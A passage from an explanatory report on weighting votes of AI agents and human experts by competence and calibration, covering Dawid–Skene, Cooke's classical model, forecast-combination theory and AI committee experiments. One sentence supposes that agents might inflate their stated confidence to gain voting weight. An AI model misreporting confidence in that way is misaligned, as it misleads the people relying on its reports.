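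Armstrong tested the method on nine models whose questions changed partway through. After a move from simple programming tasks to the harder BigCodeBench, correction reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' own confidence from 66.79 points to 12.99. After a move from science questions to business questions, correction reduced it from 18.70 to 2.85.

In a pool of 18 models tested on BigCodeBench, those that stated more confidence tended to be less accurate. When one model was right and another wrong on the same task, the more confident one was right only 42% of the time. Correcting the stated confidence raised this to 63%, and the share of tasks on which the committee chose a working program rose from 13.9% to 27.9%. On MBPP, a set of simpler tasks, that share rose from 87.9% to 92.3%, and on HumanEval the change was too small to be conclusive. These gains are relative to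 a vote weighted by uncorrected confidence, and they don't show that a committee beats its best member.

MARGIN uses the corrected confidence as the weight, but on yes-or-no questions a designer should convert it to log-odds first. The correction also takes time to learn. When Armstrong started the methods on BigCodeBench with no earlier answers to learn from, four of five simpler correction methods had lower calibration error than MARGIN.

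Developers can also train a model to have more useful confidence. Training that rewards only right answers can leave a model overconfident. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds a second reward in a method called RLCM. RLCM stops the model at several points in its reasoning, makes it answer several times from each point, and records how often it is right. A small network predicts the model's chance of success from its internal state. The model earns the second reward for predictions that are much higher at points that usually lead to right answers than at points that usually don't.

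On five mathematics tests, the ECE was 0.091 with RLCM and 0.130 with GRPO, a standard method that rewards only right answers. Accuracy was almost the same, at 61.8% and 62.1%. Wang and colleagues then had each model attempt every problem many times and compared a majority vote with a vote weighted by confidence:

| Training method | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| RLCM | 73.3% | 74.8% |
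| GRPO | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| RLCR, which rewards accurate stated confidence | 68.3% | 67.5% |

The weights helped most where the calibration was best, but even there the gain was only 1.5 percentage points. The votes came from repeated attempts by one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether confidence is comparable between different agents. Agents might also exaggerate their confidence once higher confidence gives their votes more weight.

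### Estimating competence without known answers

If nobody knows the right answers, a designer can score the agents against some other source. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, work out what happens when that source is itself sometimes wrong. A judge that is right with probability q agrees with an expert of competence p with probability

qp + (1−q)(1−p).

A judge with 60% accuracy would agree with the medical agent 58% of the time and with each outsider 52% of the time. If the designer treats these agreement rates as competences, all the weights are much too small, but the medical agent's weight is just over four times each outsider's, so it still decides alone. Abramowitz and Mattei find a similarly small loss for experts who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. When the weights come from a judge with 60% accuracy, the group is right 89.8%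 of the time, compared with 90% with ideal weights and 82% with equal weights.

An imperfect judge makes the test much longer because its errors narrow the measured gap between agents. A gap between 90% and 60% reaches two standard errors with about 15 questions, but a gap between 58% and 52% needs about 550.

The committee's own majority is a worse reference, because each agent's vote helps determine it. In the five-agent committee, the medical agent agrees with the majority on 79% of medical questions and each outsider on 70%, which gives weights of 1.33 and 0.86. Since the ratio is below 2, the committee decides exactly as it did under equal votes, and repeating the calculation gives the same weights.

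The Dawid–Skene algorithm, which two statisticians published in 1979, avoids getting stuck by keeping track of how uncertain each answer is. On yes-or-no questions, it works like this:

1. Start with the majority's answer to each question as a provisional key.
2. Use the key to estimate how often "yes" is right, how often each agent says "yes" when it is, and how often each agent says "no" when "no" is right.
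3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that "yes" is right on each question.
4. Estimate the rates again, counting a question with an 80% probability of "yes" as 0.8 of a "yes" and 0.2 of a "no".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the probabilities settle.

With very many medical questions, two further rounds in the five-agent committee lower the medical agent's estimated accuracy from 79% to 78% and each outsider's from 70% to 64%. The medical agent now has more than twice an outsider's weight, so it wins the vote if just one outsider agrees with it, and the committee's accuracy rises to 89%. Later rounds bring the estimates closer to the true values of 90% and 60%.

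*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the algorithm to language models acting as judges and stops it after 200 rounds, or earlier if no probability changes by more than one ten-millionth. The votes alone can't determine which label means "right", because reversing every estimated answer and every agent's estimated competence would fit the votes equally well. The usual solution is to pick the version that agrees with the majority.

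Dawid–Skene needs more data when there are more possible answers. Ahn points out that on a scale with K points, it estimates a K × K table for every judge. With five points, that is 25 entries, and many of them get only a few observations from a few hundred items. AGORA treats the scale as ordered and estimates one reliability and four thresholds instead.

Dawid–Skene doesn't always improve on a majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares the two methods on nine language models and four test sets. Dawid–Skene scored higher on one test set (89.5% to 88.7%) and lower on another (70.7% to 72.0%). On the other two, the difference was at most a tenth of a percentage point.

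Ai and colleagues estimate accuracies from how often pairs of agents agree. On a yes-or-no question, two independent agents with accuracies x and y give the same answer with probability xy + (1−x)(1−y). Their first estimator, OW-L, fits the accuracies to the agreement rates of all pairs.

In the five-agent committee, two outsiders agree on 52% of medical questions, and the medical agent agrees with each outsider on 58%. The 52% rate implies that outsiders are right 60% of the time, since 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The 58% rate then implies that the medical agent is right 90% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Accuracies of 40% for the outsiders and 10% for the medical agent would produce the same agreement rates, so Ai and colleagues assume that every agent does at least as well as guessing.

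The other estimator, OW-I, produces a provisional answer key and scores each agent against it. To make the key, it compares the number of votes for each answer with the number that past voting patterns would predict if the agents had chosen differently. On yes-or-no questions, each agent in effect gets a weight of 1 plus a bonus for agreeing with the others more often than chance.

Ai and colleagues expect the two estimators' weights to converge as the numbers of agents and questions grow, but the weights can differ in a small committee. In the five-agent committee, OW-I's first weights would be 1.16 for the medical agent and 1.07 for each outsider. These are so close that its answer key would match the majority's answers, and its final decisions would match those of an equal vote, with 78.6% accuracy. With enough questions, OW-L would reach 90%.

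In Ai and colleagues' main experiment, which used four models, both estimators gave the same accuracy on each of the three datasets and beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Two of the datasets had only two possible answers, so the vote could split two to two. Part of the gain probably came from breaking those ties.

### When agreement misleads

These methods treat agreement as evidence of competence because independent agents are unlikely to agree unless they are right. But agents that share training data or a base model may agree because they make the same mistakes.

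Suppose three of the four outsiders are copies of one model and always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. Because they always agree, OW-L would estimate their accuracy at close to 100%. The medical agent agrees with them on only 58% of questions, so its estimated accuracy would be about 58%. The committee would follow the copies and be right 60% of the time. A test with known answers would reveal the copies' 60% accuracy. Log-odds weights based on that test would still let the medical agent decide, so the committee would be right 90% of the time.

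Models from different companies can also fail together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues advise using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and the mistakes they share. Even a short test with known answers can reveal that agents agree on wrong answers, which no amount of unlabelled data can do.

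### When the test differs from the work

A precisely measured weight can still be wrong if the test questions differ from the ones the committee will face. Suppose the medical agent gets 90% of exam questions right but only 70% of questions from real patients, while the outsiders get 60% of both. Weights based on the exam would let the medical agent decide alone, so the committee would be right on 70% of real cases. An equal vote would be right on 71.7%, and the best weights for the real questions would reach 72.1%. Adding exam questions wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of accuracy on the exam.

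The best protection is to draw the test questions from the committee's actual work and to keep testing as that work changes. The designer must also decide how quickly to discount old answers. A longer memory reduces sampling error but makes the estimate slower to reflect change. In Armstrong's experiments, the running averages had an effective memory of about 25 answers. After the move from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, the calibration error was 13 points with that memory, 47 with a memory of about 200 answers, and 10 with a memory of about 12.

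Keeping the weights up to date also requires feedback on agents whose answers the committee didn't use. When Armstrong updated only the most confident model on each BigCodeBench task, the calibration error was 30 to 34 points higher than when every model received feedback. A rarely chosen agent had little chance to correct an outdated estimate. Armstrong suggests occasionally checking some of the other agents' answers but did not test how many checks would be enough.

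## Have performance weights beaten equal weights among human experts and forecasters?

Analysts have weighted human experts by their test results since the late 1980s, so the record is much longer than for AI agents. Performance weights have usually beaten equal weights, though by less on new questions than on the questions used to set the weights. But economic forecasters often have similar skill, and a simple average of their forecasts is hard to beat.

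### How Cooke's classical model works

The best-documented method is the classical model of the mathematician Roger Cooke, which public bodies have used for questions about nuclear safety, food-borne disease and volcanic hazards. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the procedure in detail. The experts answer the client's questions and also a set of seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example of a seed question from an American study of food-borne illness: of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016, how many contained salmonella? The answer was 200.

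Experts answer each question with three numbers. They should think that the true value has a 5% chance of lying below the first number, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. The analyst then scores each expert as follows:

1. Count how many true values fell into each of the four intervals that the three numbers create. For a well-calibrated expert, the shares should be close to 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
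2. Calculate 2N × [s₁ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ln(s₄/p₄)], where N is the number of seed questions, s₁ to s₄ are the observed shares and p₁ to p₄ are the expected ones. The **statistical accuracy** score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
3. On each question, calculate p₁ln(p₁/r₁) + … + p₄ln(p₄/r₄), where r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the plausible range that the intervals cover. The average over all questions is the **information** score, which is generally higher for narrower answers.
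4. Multiply the two scores. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their products.

The plausible range normally covers all the experts' answers and the true value, plus 10% at each end. For percentages, it can be 0 to 100. Suppose three experts answer ten questions about percentages, and each gives the same three numbers every time. The true values are spread evenly above and below 50.

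| Expert's three numbers | True values outside the expert's range | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 70 | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 79% |
| 40, 50, 60 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 20% |
| 45, 50, 55 | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0.5% |

The third expert has the highest information score but almost no weight. Between the first row and the last, the information score triples while statistical accuracy falls by a factor of more than 400, so statistical accuracy largely determines the weights. Information mainly affects the relative weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

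The analyst tries each expert's statistical accuracy as the cut-off, each time combining the experts who remain and scoring the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product. The strictest cut-off leaves only the best-calibrated expert.

One version of the model uses a separate information score for each question. An expert who gives a wide range on one question gets less weight there, which works like a partial abstention.

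The combined answer is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their three numbers instead can give a very misleading result. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the numbers gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

### Results on the questions that set the weights

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. The product of the two scores was typically 3.4 times as high with performance weights. Even relying on the best expert alone typically gave 1.8 times the score of equal weights.

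An earlier set of 45 studies gave a similar result, with performance weights ahead in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) argues that this comparison favoured Cooke's method because it used the same formula and seed questions that had set the weights. The objection also applies to the 32 wins out of 33, because the analyst chooses the cut-off to maximise the score used in the comparison.

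### Results on questions held back

A better test would use the client's own questions, but their true answers rarely become known. Colson and Cooke therefore used cross-validation. They set the weights on 80% of a study's seed questions, scored the combination on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. A study with ten seed questions has 45 such splits.

Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about 0.001. However, the typical ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score fell from 3.4 to 1.4, and ratios in individual studies ranged from 0.4 to 7.5.

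The advantage of performance weights came entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, they gave about twice as much information as equal weights but were only about 75% as statistically accurate. Performance weights therefore help somebody who needs precise estimates, but equal weights might be better if the main need is for the stated range to contain the true value.

### The dispute over cross-validation

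Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, began the argument over whether performance weights still beat equal weights on questions that weren't used to set them. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights on the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, at least that many wins would occur about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, applied the same approach to 40 studies and found no significant difference. Their earlier analysis of 28 studies had favoured performance weights, though by a smaller margin than on the questions used to set the weights.

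Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, instead split the seed questions in half and used each half to predict the other. This needs many seed questions, so only 13 studies qualified. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons, and Cooke puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012. That figure treats the two comparisons from each study as independent, although they involve the same experts. Performance weights won both comparisons in nine studies, one in two studies and neither in two. A sign test on the eleven studies where one method won both comparisons gives a probability of about 0.03, which still favours performance weights but much less strongly.

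Cooke also argues that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Removing a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly, and the new weights are then tested on that same question. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, illustrates this with a coin. One expert always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, their records are equally good, so the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one of the tails makes the first expert's record look four times as good, which raises the combined forecast for heads to 68% and leaves only 32% for tails, the result being tested. The tested result gets 32% whichever toss is removed, so over all ten tosses the combination assigns the results about 1% of the probability that a 50% forecast would.

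The coin example depends on a perfectly balanced record. For a score that is a simple average over questions, removing one question at a time gives a nearly unbiased estimate of performance on new questions. Statistical accuracy instead depends on all the answers together, so the bias may be real, but the example doesn't show how large it would be in actual studies.

Cooke's evidence for the bias also points to a weakness of the model, because a single seed question can greatly change who has influence. In a study of atmospheric dispersion with eight experts and 23 seed questions, one expert had 77% of the weight. Removing one question changed that expert's weight to between 41% and 100%, depending on which one was removed. This sensitivity helps explain why Clemen's test gave poor results.

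Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried nearly all possible splits instead of choosing one. Cooke reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of their 62 studies. Differences in software may explain some of the earlier disagreement. According to Colson and Cooke, Lin and Cheng's scores differed greatly from the published ones even before any questions were removed. Eggstaff and colleagues' program also had some errors, which its users corrected after publication.

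Clemen's other question was whether the model encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question. Applying a proper scoring rule to every question would do so, but Cooke rejects adding up such scores because they can favour badly calibrated experts. In Cooke's example, two people forecast rain on 1,000 days, each using the probabilities 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives a probability below 50%, it never rains, and when the second gives one above 50%, it always rains. The quadratic score, a proper scoring rule, still rates the second forecaster higher, at 0.835 against 0.665.

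On a committee that votes yes or no, however, the better member gets the better proper score. If each forecaster votes "rain" whenever the forecast is above 50%, the second is right every day and the first on 75% of days. The classical model would give the second almost no weight because that forecaster's stated probabilities are so inaccurate. The model's statistical accuracy score is therefore a poor basis for weighting votes by competence, even if it is useful for estimating quantities.

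### Studies since 2020

Cooke and colleagues extended the cross-validation to 49 studies, including the earlier 33, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42. As before, performance weights were more informative but had slightly lower statistical accuracy (0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights). The results depended heavily on the best expert's statistical accuracy. Where it was above 0.5, performance weights typically had 2.1 times the score of equal weights, compared with 1.2 times elsewhere.

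They also tested whether experts differ in skill or some just have better luck. For each question, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers among its members, creating "scrambled" experts who each had a mixture of everyone's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each study. If only luck separated the experts, real panels should look much like scrambled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the scrambled panels. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies.

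Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the differences between experts in the studies as a whole, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that it may be a sufficient one in about a fifth of them. In those panels, equal weights would do no worse than performance weights. The test doesn't show that ten or so seed questions are enough to measure the differences well.

Performance weights helped less with single best estimates. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.46 times that of the median of their equally weighted combined distribution, and 1.65 times that of the median of their performance-weighted one. Switching from equal to performance weights therefore cut the error by only about 12%, even on the questions used to set the weights. Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from asking the experts for ranges and combining those.

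Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, raises doubts about how much evidence the seed questions provide, because many of them concern the same quantity in different regions or years. If terrorism rises unexpectedly around the world, an expert can miss eight regional figures for that one reason, and the model counts eight separate misses. In three studies with such questions, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

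Correcting for this can change the weights. Calleo recalculated 45 published studies, counting the seed questions as only 80% of their actual number. In 29% of the studies, more than 5% of the total weight moved to different experts. Random splits have a related problem. A surprise that affects many questions will appear both in the questions that set the weights and in those that test them, so an expert who happened to anticipate it looks good on both. Calleo recommends keeping related questions on the same side of each split, which the cross-validations by Colson and Cooke and by Cooke and colleagues did not do. Their results may therefore be somewhat too favourable to performance weights.

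### Why simple averages of forecasts are hard to beat

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, worked out the best weights for two unbiased forecasts of the same number. Suppose the forecasts' errors have variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c. A weighted average that puts weight w on the first forecast has an error variance of

w²v₁ + (1−w)²v₂ + 2w(1−w)c,

which is smallest when

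w = (v₂ − c)/(v₁ + v₂ − 2c).

If the errors are independent, c is zero and each forecast's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its variance. The benefit then depends on how unequal the forecasters are:

| Error variances | Best weights | Variance with equal weights | Variance with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.2 | 54.5% and 45.5% | 0.550 | 0.545 |
| 1 and 9 | 90% and 10% | 2.5 | 0.9 |

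Compared with equal weights, the best weights reduce the variance by less than 1% in the first case and by 64% in the second. In the second case, the equal average is also worse than the better forecaster alone, whose variance is 1.

These figures assume that the variances are known. In practice, the analyst has to estimate them from past errors, and inaccurate weights add to the variance of the combined forecast. In the first case, if the forecasters' errors are normally distributed, the analyst would need about 120 past forecasts from each forecaster before the estimated weights did better on average than equal ones. In the second case, two past forecasts from each would reduce the average variance from 2.5 to about 1.4.

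Simple averages often beat weights that should be optimal, which economists call the "forecast combination puzzle." Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to error in estimating the weights. When the best weights are close to equal, the possible gain is too small to make up for this error. They also support the common advice to ignore the covariance between forecast errors when estimating weights. For example, if two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.95, the formula for optimal weights gives 134% and −34%, and a small mistake in the correlation can badly distort the weights.

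Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, add that the usual proof that the weights are optimal treats them as fixed. Estimated weights vary with the data and can be correlated with the forecasts. The combination can then be biased even if every forecast is unbiased, and it is not guaranteed to beat a simple average or even the individual forecasts.

Evidence from professional forecasters fits this explanation. In *Combining expert forecasts* (2013), Genre, Kenny and colleagues tested many weighting methods on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. Few beat the simple average for economic growth or unemployment, though the results were better for inflation.

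A committee of specialists is more like the second case in the table. On a medical question, the medical agent in the five-agent committee is wrong 10% of the time, and the other four are each wrong 40%. The puzzle is therefore a good reason to weight agents equally when their records are similar, but a weak reason to ignore a large and well-measured difference.

### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments provide better conditions for learning weights, because many people forecast hundreds of events whose outcomes soon become known. Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, weighted forecasters by their contribution to the group. The method works like this:

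1. Score the group's average forecast on past questions.
2. Remove one forecaster, recalculate the average and score it again. The forecaster's contribution is the amount by which the group's score is better with that person than without.
3. Drop everyone whose contribution is zero or negative.
4. Weight the others in proportion to their contributions.

"Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds" tested contribution weights, which are based on how much each person improves the group's forecast. Among 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events, these weights beat both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy. They also did well in a second test, which used the European Central Bank's survey. A person's own accuracy doesn't show whether the group already had the same information, so an accurate forecaster who always agrees with the group adds much less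 than one who is right when the group is wrong.

Suppose the five agents on the committee give calibrated probabilities on medical questions. The medical agent gives 90% to its favoured answer, and each of the four outsiders gives 60% to its own. Their average forecast has a mean squared error of 0.180. Removing the medical agent raises the error to 0.233, so its contribution is positive. Removing any one outsider lowers the error to 0.169, so each outsider's contribution is negative. The medical agent therefore decides alone, as it does under log-odds weights. The contributions, like the log-odds weights, have to be calculated from medical questions only.

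The Good Judgment Project won the largest of these tournaments, which ran for five years under IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports on two seasons of the project, in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. Some traded in prediction markets, while others gave probabilities, alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. The teams' forecasts beat the markets after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then adjusted the result for calibration. This comparison combines all three changes, so it doesn't show how much the performance weights contributed.

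The project also selected a small group of "superforecasters" based on their results. Colson and Cooke point out that this effectively gave 98% of participants a weight of zero.

The last adjustment usually makes the average more extreme, moving it away from 50% and towards 0 or 100%. A common formula for this "extremising" is

P′ = Pᵃ/(Pᵃ + (1−P)ᵃ),

where P is the average probability and a is a number above 1. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%.

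*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this helps. Random errors tend to pull an average towards 50%, because a forecast that should be near 100% has far more room to be too low than too high. Each forecaster also stays closer to 50% to allow for what they don't know, although the group as a whole knows more. Suppose two forecasters start at even odds, then see independent evidence, and each arrives at 75%. Their average is 75%, but the combined evidence justifies 90%, which the formula gives with a = 2. If both had seen the same evidence, 75% would be right and extremising would make the forecast overconfident.

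Extremising never moves a forecast across 50%, so it can't change a committee's answer when both kinds of error are equally bad. It can change the answer when the committee needs more than 50% certainty to act. If a hospital acts only above 80%, for instance, moving a forecast from 70% to 84% changes its decision. Agents that share training data also share much of their evidence, so a designer should set *a* closer to 1 for them than for people who have worked separately.

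*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) combined the forecasts of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions by taking the median, which gives every model the same weight. It found no significant difference in accuracy between this group and a crowd of 925 human forecasters. In a second experiment, two models' forecasts improved after they were shown the human crowd's median, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than the updated forecasts. The models are now old, and the study didn't test performance weights, so it shows only that equal weights can work well for AI forecasters.

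### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents are much cheaper to test than human experts, which matters because calibration is hard to measure with only a few questions. Cooke calculates that an expert whose 90% ranges contain only 60% of the true values has a 24% chance of getting a higher statistical accuracy score than a perfectly calibrated expert on five seed questions, and a 14% chance on ten. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Few panels of human experts could answer that many questions, but AI agents can.

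The questions still have to differ enough from one another. Calleo shows that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent ones in the three-number format. Thousands of test questions generated from one template could therefore provide much less information about an agent than the same number of independent questions. A designer would do better to draw questions from many sources.

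The classical model's weights also become unreasonable on long tests. Suppose two agents each answer 1,000 independent seed questions, and their 90% ranges contain 82% and 80% of the true values, with the misses split evenly above and below. The agents are almost equally good, but the first one's statistical accuracy is about 2.5 million times as high, so it would get practically all the weight. This happens because statistical accuracy measures the evidence against perfect calibration, which keeps growing as the test gets longer. Log-odds weights don't have this problem, since more questions only make them more precise.

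The results for equal weights among forecasters don't apply to equal votes either, because forecasters give probabilities. In the five-agent committee, an equal average of calibrated probabilities leads to the same decisions as a vote weighted by p − ½, so it is right 89.5% of the time, compared with 78.6% for equal votes. A committee could get most of the benefit of weights by averaging its agents' probabilities, if those probabilities were calibrated and honestly reported.

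Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's approach to language models. They gave each model a separate weight in each subject, based on the average logarithm of the probability it had given to the right answers on seed questions. This replaced the product of the two scores and the cut-off. One panel had three leading models and the other added four generally weaker ones. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question.

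| Panel and test | Majority vote | Equal average | Subject weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, MMLU | 94.2% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| Three models, MMLU-Pro | 87.0% | 86.0% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Seven models, MMLU | 92.3% | 92.1% | 94.3% | 93.5% |
| Seven models, MMLU-Pro | 84.2% | 83.8% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

The weights made little difference on MMLU with three models and helped most with seven, as the Bates–Granger formula would suggest. Zheng and Zhang describe the three leading models as similar in ability, but one of them scored only 73.6% on MMLU-Pro, which may explain why weights also helped the three-model committee on that benchmark. With seven models on MMLU-Pro, the weights mainly reduced how much the weaker models lowered accuracy, and the committee still did no better than its best model.

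In a test of seven models on MMLU-Pro, giving each model a separate weight for each subject beat giving it a single overall weight only when there were enough seed questions. With five seed questions per subject, subject weights gave 85.9% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for overall weights. With fifty per subject, subject weights gave 87.4%, compared with 86.8%.

Zheng and Zhang also added five simulated specialists to the three leading models. Each specialist was highly accurate in one subject and unreliable in the others. Subject weights reached 94.2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 92.6% for an equal average and 89.7% for a majority vote. Overall weights did worst, at 89.4%, because the specialists' poor results in other subjects masked their strength in one. The experiment confirms that subject weights can be used to identify specialists when agents' accuracy differs greatly between subjects.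 Real agents' accuracy may vary much less, in which case subject weights would help less.

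## Do weighted votes beat equal votes in experiments with AI agents?

In most experiments that count the same AI agents' answers both ways, weighted votes have been more accurate than equal votes. The gain is usually 0.5 to 6 percentage points, and much of it probably comes from breaking ties. Weighted votes have beaten the committee's best single member less consistently than they have beaten equal votes, and that member is also cheaper to run than the whole committee.

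### Weights estimated from agreement

Ai and colleagues tested their two estimators, which need no answer key, mainly on a committee of four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the models judged which of two responses was better. On MMLU, they chose from four possible answers, and on ARMMAN, they judged whether a pregnant woman or new mother was likely to drop out of a health programme run by phone.

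| Questions | Equal votes | Weighted votes | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.21% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
| MMLU | 89.32% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| ARMMAN | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The three gains over equal votes are unlikely to be due to chance, since each has a p-value below 0.001. On MMLU, though, GPT-4o alone did better than the committee. Ai and colleagues object that a designer without an answer key can't know which model is best. That objection partly applies even to a designer who can test the models, because telling GPT-4o's 91% from the Qwen model's 89% would take well over a thousand questions.

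Most of the gain probably comes from breaking ties between the four models. On a question with two options, weighting can change a result other than a two–two split only if one model outweighs the other three combined. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4o was right 73% of the time and the Qwen model 72%, so neither comes close to that weight. An equal vote with the strongest model as tie-breaker might therefore do nearly as well, if the designer knows which model is strongest.

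The results on the "hard" subset of MMLU fit this explanation. The subset contains 13,886 questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer. Equal votes scored 17.23% and weighted votes 24.79%, a much larger gain than on MMLU as a whole. But the right answer can get at most two votes on these questions, so an equal vote is right only if the models split two–two and a coin toss picks the right answer. A score of 17.23% therefore implies that about 34% of the questions split that way. If the weighted vote succeeded only on those, it was right on about 72% of them, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A designer can't apply the weights to the hard subset alone, because identifying its questions requires the answer key.

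The gain should be larger when competences differ more. In a simulation with four independent agents that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, Ai and colleagues found that ideal weights raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 85.1% to 91.4%. They also tested all 16 committees made up of one model, strong or weak, from each of the four families. Across the three datasets, the estimator that fits accuracies to agreement rates beat equal votes in 47 of 48 cases, by up to 14.2 points. Some of the weaker models had an obvious bias that the weights could correct for. On ARMMAN, GPT-3.5 chose option A 76% of the time, while the smaller Qwen model chose it only 21% of the time.

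With all eight models on one committee, weighted votes again beat equal votes. But they did worse than weighted votes among the four strong models:

| Questions | Equal votes, four strong models | Equal votes, all eight | Weighted votes, four strong models | Weighted votes, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 70.2% | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
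| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 84.4% | 85.8% | 85.1% |

On these datasets, leaving out the weak models improved accuracy more than weighting them did. An equal vote among the four strong models beat a weighted vote among all eight on MMLU and ARMMAN, and nearly matched it on UltraFeedback. Adding agents doesn't lower accuracy when the weights are right, so the estimated weights must have been wrong, probably because two models from one family make some of the same mistakes.

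### Weights from a short test

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DarkForest*, ran one of the few experiments with agents trained in different fields. Their committees had three small models of seven or eight billion parameters, mostly from 2024. For mathematics and general knowledge, they used a general model, a programming model and a mathematics model, and for law, a general model, a finance model and a law model. They set each agent's weight by testing it on 70 to 100 questions with known answers.

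Each agent's weight was its smoothed accuracy. The full DarkForest system also scores how reliable each combination of agents has been, accounts for the agents' confidence, and uses another model call to check the result.

| Benchmark | Equal votes | Weighted votes | Full DarkForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 71.2% | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (2,100 questions) | 53.00% | 56.38% | 58.38% |
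| LegalBench (500 questions) | 65.00% | 66.60% | 68.00% |

Weights based on raw accuracy change few results, as in the five-agent committee. With three agents, one agent can outvote two that agree only if its accuracy is higher than theirs added together. The weights therefore matter mainly when all three agents give different answers and an equal vote would pick one at random. Such three-way splits can be common on MATH, where answers are open-ended, and on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options.

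Most LegalBench questions have only two possible answers, so three valid votes always produce a majority and the weights have little effect. Weighting gained eight questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. LegalBench also covers only law, so the experiment never had to shift weight from the law model to the finance model. The experiment shows that a test of about 100 questions can produce useful weights, but it provides little evidence about changing the weights from field to field.

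### Giving a language model the track record

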